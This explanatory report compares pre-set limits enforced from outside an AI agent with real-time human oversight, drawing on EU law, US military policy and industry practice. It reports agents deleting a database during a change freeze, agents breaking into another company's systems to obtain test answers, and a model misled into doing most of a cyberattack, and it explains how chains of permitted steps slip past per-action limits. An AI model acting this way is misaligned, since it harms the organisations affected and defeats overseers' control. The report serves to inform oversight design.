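# Boundary controls for autonomous AI: pre-set halts, access limits and compute governance in place of real-time human oversight

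## What boundary controls are and why response time matters

Boundary controls are limits that people set before an AI system acts and that something outside the system enforces, with no person judging each action. Examples include a ceiling on what a purchasing program may spend and a rule that suspends a program once its error count passes a set number. Engineers have long governed fast machinery this way. The idea moved into AI policy as companies began to deploy AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own and act faster than a person can review. Several governments, companies and researchers now want to use such limits for work that human supervisors used to do. Others accept them only as an addition to human supervision, or doubt that they will restrain a capable system.

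### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little human direction, using tools such as code, browsers, accounts or payment systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines the term similarly and adds that agents may hand work to other agents. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) writes in its guidance for companies, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), that there is no consensus definition, but that most definitions include some independent planning and several steps of action toward a goal set by a user.

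Most current agents use a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to plan their work. The model receives a task, drafts a plan and calls a tool, meaning it sends another program a request to write a file, search a database or move money. It uses the result to pick the next step, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete or something stops it. A reader can ignore a chatbot's mistake, but an agent's mistake may be a payment that has already left the account.

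IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and their permissions. Autonomy is the agent's freedom to decide how to reach its goal. An agent that may read every file in a company but change none of them has a fairly small action-space, even if it plans all its own work. Computer use agents have a very large one because they operate a desktop and browser directly, so they can do almost anything a person could do at the same machine. Boundary controls mostly narrow the action-space, while requiring human approval reduces autonomy.

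### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for human supervision describe where a person stands relative to the cycle of decision and action. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by default while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, nobody takes part while the system runs, although someone may read the records afterward. The 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defense research agency DARPA, kept humans out of the loop by barring human help. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that the competing programs still found 54 of the 63 vulnerabilities that the organizers had planted.

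A person in the loop can stop a bad action before it happens, but the agent then works at that person's pace. If an agent could make one payment a second but a single reviewer needed 30 seconds to check each one carefully, its output would fall from 3,600 payments an hour to 120. A person on the loop does not slow the agent down, but may therefore step in too late to stop a bad action. Burak Oktenli argues in a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that an action finished before the watcher can step in has in practice gone ahead without authority.

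In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) judge that approving every step becomes impossible as agents take on longer chains of action. Their companion report on agents still includes human oversight among its ten principles, along with narrow access and a means of interruption. It proposes that people decide at defined points, according to the risk and reversibility of the action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) explains that because agents are built to be flexible, nobody can list every sequence of actions one might take, so some judgment has to happen while it runs. The basic difficulty is that the speed of agents favors rules written beforehand, but their open-endedness makes such rules hard to write.

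### What counts as a boundary control

A boundary control is enforced from outside the model, so it limits what the system can do whatever the model's tendencies are. Training aims instead at alignment, a model's tendency to use its abilities in line with human intentions. Written instructions belong with training, because they work only if the model follows them. IMDA therefore advises companies to block tools an agent should not use rather than telling the agent not to use them.

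In July 2025, an agent deleted a company's live production database during a freeze on changes. The agent had acknowledged the freeze, but nothing between its decision and the database enforced it, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on provable limits for agents. The paper also reports the same kind of gap in its researchers' own software, where everything an operator could inspect looked correct. According to the paper, asking which test would fail if someone deleted the enforcement would have exposed the gap.

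Monitoring means inspecting a system for problems while it runs, which does not stop anything by itself. If it sends an alarm to an engineer's phone, the arrangement is a human on the loop. Monitoring becomes part of a boundary control when a preset rule uses the same measurement to cut the agent's connection automatically.

Manheim and Homewood's *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) draws a related distinction between control and oversight, terms that policy documents often use interchangeably. In their account, control happens before or during operation and is meant to prevent failures. Oversight is either a governance function or happens afterwards, and mostly serves to detect failures, repair them or give people reasons to avoid future ones. Oversight meant to prevent harm therefore needs a working control to act through, such as an off switch.

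Their "control" is broader than boundary controls, since it includes training, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and a person approving actions live. The closest match in their scheme is "technical control", meaning programmed constraints, isolated environments and rule-based limits. Their standard example is a car engine's fuel injector, which works too quickly for any driver to supervise and runs entirely within programmed limits. In their view, limits suffice without a person only where designers can specify the situations in which the limits must apply. Designers can do this for an engine, but it is much less clear that they can for a general-purpose agent. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, takes a more permissive view. Drawing on the debate over autonomous weapons, Wood argues that people can keep control without exercising it in real time, by setting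 the parameters of use and restricting where a system is deployed.

Boundary controls come in three kinds. A pre-set halt is a rule, fixed in advance, that stops or suspends a system when a stated condition is met. An access limit restricts the files, networks, accounts and tools a system can reach. Compute governance uses rules or technical controls on computing power to limit what AI systems people can build or run.

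A pre-set halt has a trigger, which is the measurable condition that sets it off, and a safe state, which is the condition it brings the system to. Designers choose the safe state so that stopping does no further harm, and the right choice depends on how the system is used. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car that responds to a fault by pulling over and waiting for instructions. This plan depends on someone noticing the fault, so it may stop working once the same car makes deliveries with nobody inside.

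The guiding rule for access limits is least privilege, which means a system gets only the access its current task needs. A common way to apply it is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits which files, networks and tools a program can reach. Access authority is the power to grant, narrow or withdraw an AI system's access. A control fails closed if it refuses the action when permission is missing, late or unclear. IMDA recommends this default when, for example, the human approver cannot be reached.

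Compute means the chips and processing time used to train or run an AI system. The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation.

### The arithmetic of response time

Response time is the time from the start of harmful activity until a stop takes effect. It has three parts, since someone or something must detect the problem, decide to stop the system and make the stop effective. A rough formula connects it to the damage:

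**Loss is at most the smaller of (a) a fixed limit and (b) the rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time to take effect).**

The formula is this report's own simplification, not a published result. It treats harm as something that builds up at a steady rate and can be counted in a single unit.

Take a faulty agent that sends out $1,000 a second in payments it should not make.

| Arrangement | Response time | Loss | Loss with half the computing power |
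|---|---|---|---|
| A person watches; no spending limit | 10 minutes | $600,000 | $300,000 |
| An automatic halt; no spending limit | 2 seconds | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| A $5,000 spending limit; nobody watches | Does not matter | $5,000 | $5,000 |

The halt shortens the delay before the payments stop. A person has to notice the payments, work out that they are wrong, perhaps call a manager, and then find the switch. When a rule has been set in advance, the decision is already made, so only detecting the fault and stopping the system take time. In computer security, the available time can be very short. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites a finding by the security firm CrowdStrike of an intrusion that spread from one machine to others in 27 seconds. However, the two seconds in the table assume a trigger that recognizes the fault. If the bad payments look like ordinary ones, the halt never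 fires.

The spending limit works whether or not anyone notices that the agent has gone wrong, and the agent in the example reaches it after five seconds. But it blocks good payments as well as bad ones, so whoever sets it must leave room for normal business. IMDA describes how Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, does this for an agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets a ceiling on the total bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin, and a hardware check outside the agent blocks anything above it. An access limit like this caps the loss from a faulty run, but the run could still misdirect money below the ceiling.

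Compute limits work by slowing the agent down. In the last column of the table, halving an agent's computing power halves the number of payments it sends. This assumption is plausible for work that keeps the chips busy, but wrong for an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a bank to reply. Compute also determines how many copies can run at once. Ten copies of the faulty agent would lose $10,000 a second, or $6 million before the person stops them. A spending limit would also have to cover all ten copies together, because giving each its own $5,000 allowance would raise the total cap to $50,000.

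Stopping an agent may not stop any helpers it has started, and the response time for those helpers keeps increasing until they stop too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends passing the shutdown signal to every helper, giving each a limited lifespan in case the signal fails, and capping the number of helpers and the rate of their requests across the whole platform. The caps limit the damage from any helpers that keep running.

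One control can be both a cap and a trigger. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that help run computer networks, describes budgets for tool calls, the text a model reads and writes, elapsed time and the risk of a forbidden change. The software adds up what each step uses, and when a total reaches its budget, the agent must stop, hand over to a person or undo its work. Five payments of at most $1,000 each can total no more than $5,000, the same limit as before.

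The formula also shows that a human watcher is good enough when harm builds slowly, however fast the agent computes. If the faulty agent lost $1 a second, the person who needs ten minutes would stop it after $600, well inside the spending limit.

### When one act does all the harm

A faster response does not reduce the harm when a single irreversible act causes all of it, such as deleting a database that has no backup. The damage is complete once the command has run, so a halt two seconds later saves no more than a person intervening ten minutes later. A spending limit would not help either, since deletion costs nothing. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) similarly warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks may be of no use against agents that take consequential and irreversible actions.

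In such cases the limit has to apply to the act itself. An agent without permission to delete the database cannot delete it, however fast it acts. Alternatively, the deletion can wait for a person's approval, which restores human oversight for that step. Sometimes the operator can make the act reversible. Manheim and Homewood point out that banks miss some fraud as it happens but still recover the money by reversing the transaction in time.

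Dayos, a software company whose practice IMDA describes, sorts its internal IT requests along these lines, scoring each type by severity, reversibility and whether human review is realistic. Its agent handles about 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer because any error can be fixed, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 percent, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent is barred from the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes and updates to live systems.

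Ghanem also makes reversibility a criterion, alongside time-criticality, for how much autonomy to allow, and the two can conflict. Disconnecting a hospital's network during a cyberattack may be urgent but may also cause irreversible harm, so waiting for approval and letting the agent act at once are both dangerous.

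## The case for keeping a person in the loop

Defenders of human approval accept that it slows an agent down, but they hold that some decisions need a person anyway, because people can judge situations the rules don't cover, someone has to answer for the outcome, and a machine has no standing to make decisions about a person's life or rights. Political leaders mostly state this as a principle without arguing for it. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham stated it very broadly in November 2026: "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Laws and military rules show the reasons more clearly, although they require less than the principle suggests.

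### Why a person

A person reviewing an AI agent's actions can catch mistakes that nobody thought to prohibit in advance. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver goods in person, dressed in a blue blazer, as *Regulating AI Agents* recounts. In a later trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Nobody listing forbidden actions would have thought of live fish, but a person asked to approve the order would probably have refused it. A spending limit would still have capped the newspaper's loss, which came to over $1,000, without anyone foreseeing the order. The case for human review is therefore stronger where no simple quantity measures the harm, as when an agent sends a patient's records to the wrong person.

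A rule also has its author's blind spots. Suppose a company worried about crashes suspends its agent when the error count passes a limit. If the agent pays the wrong supplier without detecting the mistake, the count doesn't rise and the agent keeps running. Laws can have the same weakness. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that the European Union's AI Act assumes systems with fairly stable risks and clearly divided responsibilities, because legislators wrote it before agents were widely used. Reviewers have blind spots too, and may share them with the rule's author if both work for the same company. But a reviewer sees the actual case and can ask questions about it.

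The argument from accountability is that a person can answer for a decision only if they knew about it and had the power to change it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes what can happen when a control is nobody's responsibility. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Any rider could have pressed the marked stop button, but it was not their job, and they passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing it, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later.

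Accountability is a reason to give a named person the duty to act, but that person need not approve every action. A human resources director who sets a ceiling on a payroll run is as easy to identify as a clerk who approves each transfer, and may have more control if the clerk has only 30 seconds per payment. Defenders of live approval can reply that when something unforeseen goes wrong below the ceiling, the director can say that nobody could have predicted it, whereas the clerk saw the payment and let it through. So accountability favors live approval mainly for harms that are hard to predict but easy to recognize.

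The argument from legitimacy holds that a person who may lose their liberty is owed a decision by another person, even if software would make fewer mistakes. The AI Act contains a rule of this kind for software that identifies people from recorded footage. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, which gives the text from before a 2026 amendment, police may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the software's output. Burnham made a democratic version of the argument, saying that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". If reviewers were shown to approve whatever the machine proposes, the argument from legitimacy would be weaker, because no person would really be deciding.

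### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The Act's main rules on human oversight cover only "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, or if it is intended for use in one of eight listed areas, such as the administration of justice or access to education. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that agents are not automatically high-risk. The rules would probably cover an agent that selects university applicants but not one that orders office supplies.

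Under Article 14, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies;
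- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which researchers have measured in many studies of human overseers;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

The last item, Article 14(4)(e), calls for a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. A button that cut the power to a surgical robot in the middle of an incision would presumably fail this test. The provider therefore has to work out beforehand what a safe state is, as the designer of a pre-set halt does, but here a person rather than a measurement triggers the stop. Perez objects that such provisions rarely specify who may stop a system, when they may do so, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time. Article 26 fills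 part of this gap by requiring the organization that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

For most high-risk systems, these duties put a person on the loop, meaning the overseer can override a decision but does not have to approve it first. Article 14(5) goes further for remote biometric identification (recognizing people at a distance, for example by their faces). Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this rule for police, migration, border control and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate, even though false matches in these areas could be among the most damaging to people's rights.

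Article 14 does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on July 27 postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of December 2, 2027 for systems in the eight listed areas and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

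### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires designers to build weapons so that the people in charge keep "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many accounts misread this as a requirement for a human in the loop. A 2018 US government white paper calls "appropriate" a flexible term. The right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

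The standard requires human judgment about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, including a decision that the use will be careful and will comply with the law of war. Nobody has to steer the weapon or approve each target, so a commander might meet the standard by deciding to activate a system in a particular area for a particular time and letting it select its own targets.

The directive's three classes of weapon (semi-autonomous, human-supervised and fully autonomous) correspond to a human in, on and out of the loop. The directive permits even fully autonomous weapons, but senior officials must approve the weapons it covers before formal development begins and again before troops receive them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for an urgent military need.

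The directive also sets fixed limits. Tests must show that a weapon finishes its engagements within a time, an area and other constraints that match the commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. The preset limit then determines when the weapon has to return to a person, which is close to Wood's view that people can keep control by setting the parameters of use. The directive does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities, so it sets no standard for software agents that attack or defend computer networks.

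### What leaders said in November 2026

US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It does not say that Trump agreed, and it does not mention military decisions.

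The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific agreement in a television interview. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of it. One says humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other says "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The difference matters for weapons that act quickly. The second version would allow software to choose every target once a general had approved the campaign, but the first would not.

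Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans in control of military AI appeared in no written statement after their talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Trump told reporters on November 20 that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what these would be or how they would apply. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

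Xi and President Joe Biden had made a narrower but better documented agreement in November 2024, when they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both a White House statement and an official Chinese summary included this, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024).

Burnham spoke to a parliamentary committee on November 30, 2026, and 10 Downing Street published the main points. He wants the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will lead in 2027, to sign a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. The first is that AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others concern openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and use for public benefit. Burnham also wants human control "at every level" of AI development,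 the Associated Press reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

Britain has put its proposal in writing, but no other country has signed it. Its first guardrail describes a person on the loop, and an agent that stops at a fixed limit and calls for help might also satisfy it. Bessent's first version comes closest to requiring a person in the loop, but it exists only as a remark in an interview.

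### Answers to the problem of speed

One way to keep a person in the loop is to make the system wait for review. In the earlier example, an agent could make 3,600 payments an hour, but one reviewer could check only 120. Checking every payment without slowing the agent would take 30 reviewers, or 60 under a two-person rule like the one in Article 14(5). Few companies would pay for that to catch an occasional wrong invoice. But when the decision is whether to arrest someone, a delay does little harm compared with a mistake, and a few careful decisions may be enough.

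Holding only irreversible actions for approval takes much less of the reviewer's time. If one payment in 50 cannot be recovered, the reviewer checks 72 an hour, which takes 36 minutes, and the other 3,528 go through without delay. But someone has to define "irreversible" beforehand, and that definition can miss cases, as any other rule can. An agent might also do permanent damage through many small steps that each look reversible. Selective approval therefore depends on a boundary control to select the cases a person reviews.

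Some actions cannot wait for a person's approval, such as cutting off an intruder who can spread through a network in seconds. For these, supporters of human oversight can still argue against deploying systems that people cannot supervise. Article 14 supports this position, since a high-risk system that nobody could oversee effectively would not comply. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote in a letter cited by Burnham that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. US Representative Yassamin Ansari goes further and wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, VOA reports. However, refusing to deploy a defensive system puts the people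 it would protect at a disadvantage, because attackers will not slow down to match.

The main objection is that whoever waits for a person to decide will lose to a rival who does not. Kitsch Liao, an analyst at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. Companies face a similar pressure if customers prefer faster service.

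Defenders reply that a common rule removes the disadvantage, which is plausible within one market. The AI Act covers any provider that sells AI systems in the EU, wherever it is based, so a careful firm would not lose European customers to a foreign one that skipped oversight. However, governments also face competitive pressure. When the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, adopted the amendment delaying the high-risk rules, a minister speaking for its presidency called the package a step towards "a more competitive European Union", according to the Council's *Artificial Intelligence* press release.

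Between rival militaries, the same reply works only if each side believes the other is waiting too. Bessent said that the agreement with China had "nothing to do with competition", since both sides had accepted the same condition. But an approval step is software and procedure inside a command system, where a foreign government could hardly inspect it, and either side could remove it in a crisis. Liao gives a reason to keep a person involved even if the two sides don't trust each other. Without clear limits on which decisions stay in human hands, Liao argues, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations, and deadly mistakes would recur until one was catastrophic. A military that expects such mistakes has its own reason to accept some delay, though how much depends on how often its reviewers would catch them.

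## The case for limits set in advance and enforced from outside

Supporters of boundary controls accept that an agent may finish its work before anyone can review it, so they want people to set its limits in advance, when there is time to think, and something outside the agent to enforce them. If the agent lacks a permission it needs, it does nothing, so a late answer from a person causes delay instead of harm.

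People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on such limits. In a 2026 debate, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni and the MIT professor Max Tegmark, who is much more alarmed about AI, agreed that AI systems should get only the access they need, according to *Etzioni on AI* (Etzioni, 2026). They agreed on this even though they disagreed about whether OpenAI's models escaping a test environment that summer was a case of rogue AI or human error.

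### How the argument works

Whoever sets an agent's spending limit can take a week, ask an accountant, and test the figure on last year's payments, while a clerk checking a payment may have only 30 seconds. Stock exchanges decide beforehand how far prices must fall before trading pauses, partly because it is hard to think carefully about that threshold during a crash.

Limits set in advance can also rule out methods without settling any question about an AI system's goals. The philosopher Robert Trumbull argues in *An ethicist's take* (2026) that the debate over AI risk focuses too much on whether AI systems share human goals and too little on how they may pursue them. Trumbull wants companies and policymakers to decide in advance what agents may not use as a tool. The essay's example is the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were apparently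 trying to get the answers to a test, and they used another company's computers to do it. A limit that kept them off outside systems would not have required anyone to identify that goal.

The second step, enforcement from outside, matters because people can bypass a model's own safeguards through what they tell it. Oktenli's essay for the Modern War Institute describes a cyberattack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. State-linked attackers deceived a model by presenting the operation as an authorized defensive exercise, and the model then did most of the work of breaking into about thirty organizations. Its safeguards depended on how it interpreted the situation, which the attackers had distorted.

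*Agent Safety is a Box* (Brooker, 2026), by an engineer at Amazon Web Services, adds that safeguards inside an agent conflict with the reason for using one. Companies value agents for finding ways around obstacles nobody planned for, but this flexibility makes it hard to guarantee what the agents will do. Brooker therefore runs the agent in a sandbox whose only exit is a gateway that determines which tools the agent can use and checks each request against fixed rules. Network controls block every other route out.

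Brooker's example is a rule that allows only one refund per order, for no more than the purchase price. If a shop has 1,000 orders of $40 each, the agent can refund at most $40,000, whatever anyone writes to it. But the gateway has to look up the price in the shop's own records. If it relied on the agent to report the price, anyone who tricked the agent into reporting a higher one could get a larger refund through.

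The third step reverses the usual default of a human on the loop, which is that the weapon acts unless someone objects. Suppose a weapon proposes a strike and waits 60 seconds, but an officer takes 90 seconds to answer "no". Under the usual default, the strike has gone ahead 30 seconds before the answer. A weapon that fails closed aborts when the 60 seconds run out. But if the officer had answered "yes", that weapon would have to ask again, and the target might be gone.

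Waiting for a person's permission by default works when waiting does less harm than a wrong action, as with most payments. But a ship under missile attack could be sunk if it waited a minute, and an enemy who knew the rule could jam the radio link so that permission never arrived. Designers can let defensive actions go ahead without permission, but the system then acts without a person when there is least time to correct it.

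### Oktenli's three rules

Oktenli applies this reasoning to military systems. In his view, US policy requires human judgment over the use of force but has no mechanism to ensure that anyone exercises it before a fast system acts. He identifies three gaps and proposes a design rule for each.

| Gap | Rule meant to close it |
|---|---|
| A system that acts by default can finish before the person watching steps in | Before a high-stakes action, hold for a fixed time and abort if permission does not come |
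| An enemy can persuade the system that a hostile task is authorized | Enforce permission outside the AI model, ideally with hardware the system does not control |
| Many steps that each look harmless can add up to serious harm | Match the system's freedom to what the action touches, and require a person's approval where harm may be irreversible |

Under the third rule, a drone could move or collect more sensor data on its own, but a strike near protected civilian infrastructure would need a person's approval. It would also hand decisions back to a person if there were signs that its inputs were unreliable. At each point, it could act, hand over, hold or abort.

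The first two rules address their gaps fairly directly. The third addresses its gap less well because it still restricts each action according to what that action touches. A drone could take a hundred low-stakes steps, none of them near anything protected, and still end up somewhere it should not be.

Oktenli has a stake in such designs, and lists four provisional US patents on them in a research proposal to DARPA, *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*. One design cuts a vehicle's authority in stages as its sensors become less trustworthy, from full speed to half, then a quarter, and finally motors off. The proposal reports unsafe actions in 3.4 percent of cases across 350 simulated runs, against 42.3 percent for a simple on-off threshold.

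The planned physical tests would count an action as unsafe if it exceeded the speed or turn rate allowed at the vehicle's current level of authority. If the simulations used the same definition, the result shows that the design obeys its own limits, but it is much weaker evidence that those limits prevent accidents. *Authority-Governed UAV Autonomy for Contested Environments* (Oktenli, 2026) reports that a related drone design detected failing sensors in under 200 milliseconds, but the simulated clock left out hardware delays. Neither set of simulations tested whether an enemy could persuade a model to act unsafely, or whether individually harmless steps could add up to harm.

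### Garman's case for putting limits before shutdown

AWS chief executive Matt Garman made a commercial version of the argument in an essay on November 23, 2026. He wants engineers to build systems so that "outcomes are controlled regardless of what's running inside them", as Bensinger (2026) reported for Reuters in *Amazon's AWS CEO says engineering, not kill switches, is path to AI*. Garman sees a kill switch, or emergency shutdown, as a last resort and compares it to a car's emergency brake, which drivers keep but do not rely on as their main protection.

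The main protection would be limits on access. Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a 'kill switch'* quotes Garman as saying that an agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer. He also wants developers to stress-test these limits and monitor their models continuously. One reason he doesn't rely on a model's good behavior is that models change so often that the tendencies people see today may be gone in a few months, according to TechRadar's *Get the foundation right* (2026).

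An access limit can prevent harm, whereas a shutdown ends harm that has already begun. In the Hugging Face case, both companies noticed suspicious activity, but only after the agents had reached systems they should never have been able to touch. Garman's argument therefore favors access limits over halts, including automatic ones, and gives less support to boundary controls as a whole. Garman also compares AI models to water that finds any crack in a foundation, which suggests that a limit with one gap may not hold for long.

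AWS would profit if customers accepted this view. It is a business of roughly $150 billion a year and the primary training partner of the AI company Anthropic, according to Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*. Its customers' agents run on its machines, so a rule that made companies shut agents down more readily could cost it money. At its annual conference eight days after the essay, AWS launched products for limiting agents. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines* (2026) describes one that gives every agent its own verifiable identity and credentials. Still, Garman allowed that acting responsibly might mean halting production of new models even while competitors release theirs.

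Anyone can check Brooker's refund arithmetic, regardless of who employs him, but the broader sales claims deserve more doubt. Swami Sivasubramanian, the AWS vice president for AI agents, said a new product called Greenlight would stop "rogue and unpredictable behaviour", according to PTI's *AI agents will transform work, but safety must be engineered in*. Greenlight uses automated reasoning, a way of proving mathematically that a system obeys stated rules. Proving that an agent obeys the rules as written does not establish that those rules cover every harm.

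### The precedent of autonomous weapons

Fixed limits on unsupervised machines are much older than AI. The 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them ceased to control them. In the terms used for AI, the rule required a pre-set halt, triggered by elapsed time, that put the mine in a safe state.

In 2020 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute applied similar thinking to modern weapons in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. They treated limits on a weapon's targets, duration and area of operation as one form of human control. They reasoned that someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when, but the law of war still requires that person to judge whether the attack will be lawful.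 That judgment holds only while circumstances stay roughly as expected. An officer can say with some confidence what a weapon that attacks only radars will find in 20 minutes over a small stretch of open sea, but nobody could predict what a weapon would find while searching a populated province for a week.

The limits therefore keep the weapon within the period and place that a person was able to assess. The US directive on autonomous weapons uses time and area in a similar way, and Wood's argument for control without real-time supervision comes from the same debate. But the ICRC and the Stockholm institute proposed combining these limits with controls on the surroundings, such as keeping civilians out of the area, and with human supervision and the ability to intervene. In 2021 the ICRC also called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, so it did not think limits on area and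 duration could make every use acceptable.

Software agents are harder to confine this way. A list of the computers an agent may contact can serve as the area limit, but time is a poor guide to how much an agent will do. Oktenli writes of agents that make hundreds of small decisions a minute. At 300 a minute, a 20-minute permission covers 6,000 decisions, and long before it expires, the agent's own actions may have changed the situation that someone assessed at the start.

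### Harm from permitted steps

A limit that checks one action at a time can miss harm that comes from the whole sequence. Oktenli himself raises this as a problem, and it is a serious one for fixed limits. For example, an office agent may have permission to open a salary file, summarize documents and email suppliers. By doing all three in a row, it could send the company's salaries to a supplier without breaking a rule.

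The sample gateway rule in Brooker's post, for example, permits any refund below $500. A hundred refunds of $499 would each pass the check and together cost $49,900. The stricter rule of one refund per order prevents this, but the gateway must then keep a record of earlier refunds, which the sample rule doesn't require.

The simplest response is to limit totals. This works whatever order the steps come in, but only if the harm can be counted. It would not stop the salary leak, because a single email is enough to cause it.

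To prevent leaks, designers can limit combinations of access. For example, an agent that can read private files can be blocked from sending email or anything else outside the company. Someone has to decide which combinations are dangerous, though, and twenty tools make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Brooker concedes that today's permission systems tend not to combine rules across tools. Two agents can also recreate a forbidden combination if one reads a private file and passes a summary to another that can send email, so the limits have to track the information as well as each agent's access.

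Time limits cut short a long sequence of actions by making permissions expire. For a fast agent, a cap on the number of actions does this better.

Some supporters would instead monitor the whole sequence of an agent's actions. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly recommends observing agents continuously and stepping in when they depart from the path the operator expects. The system could then take away some of the agent's tools or send its work to a person. This might catch a leak that no rule on totals or combinations covers, but unlike a spending cap, it works only if the monitor recognizes the pattern. The article gives no measurements of how often such monitoring succeeds.

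### Replacing a person or needing one less often

Supporters agree that a person should not approve every step, but they differ over what people should do instead. Sivasubramanian wants them on the loop, where they set the limits and answer for the results. He argues that a reviewer who must approve every step will eventually approve without checking. Amazon likewise holds whoever deployed an agent responsible if the agent writes and runs a script that causes an outage, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. The same article reports that IBM wants human accountability at every stage of AI development and warns that a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering". Presumably IBM means that a reviewer with little real control takes the blame for other people's choices.

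The O'Reilly article proposes letting routine, reversible steps proceed within limits that people approved earlier, and stopping the agent for a check only when the stakes change. It predicts that such checks will be rare, but it also calls for one whenever an action affects outside systems or users, which covers nearly everything a customer service agent does. These checks may not be much of a burden if software carries them out, but if people do, the agent can again work only as fast as they can review its actions.

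Oktenli keeps a person in the loop for strikes that risk irreversible harm, so his limits only reduce how often a person must decide. If the person doesn't answer in time, the system aborts the strike. The person can still make a bad decision, and an officer who knows that the strike will lapse in 60 seconds may feel pressed to approve it.

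## The case against relying on outside limits

Two groups reject reliance on outside limits, for different reasons. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a sufficiently capable system to get past any limits people set. Critics of a legally required "kill switch", including Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market US think tank, worry more about the people who would control it. They expect governments to misuse it, attackers to target it, and companies to treat having one as proof of safety.

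### Outwitting the limits

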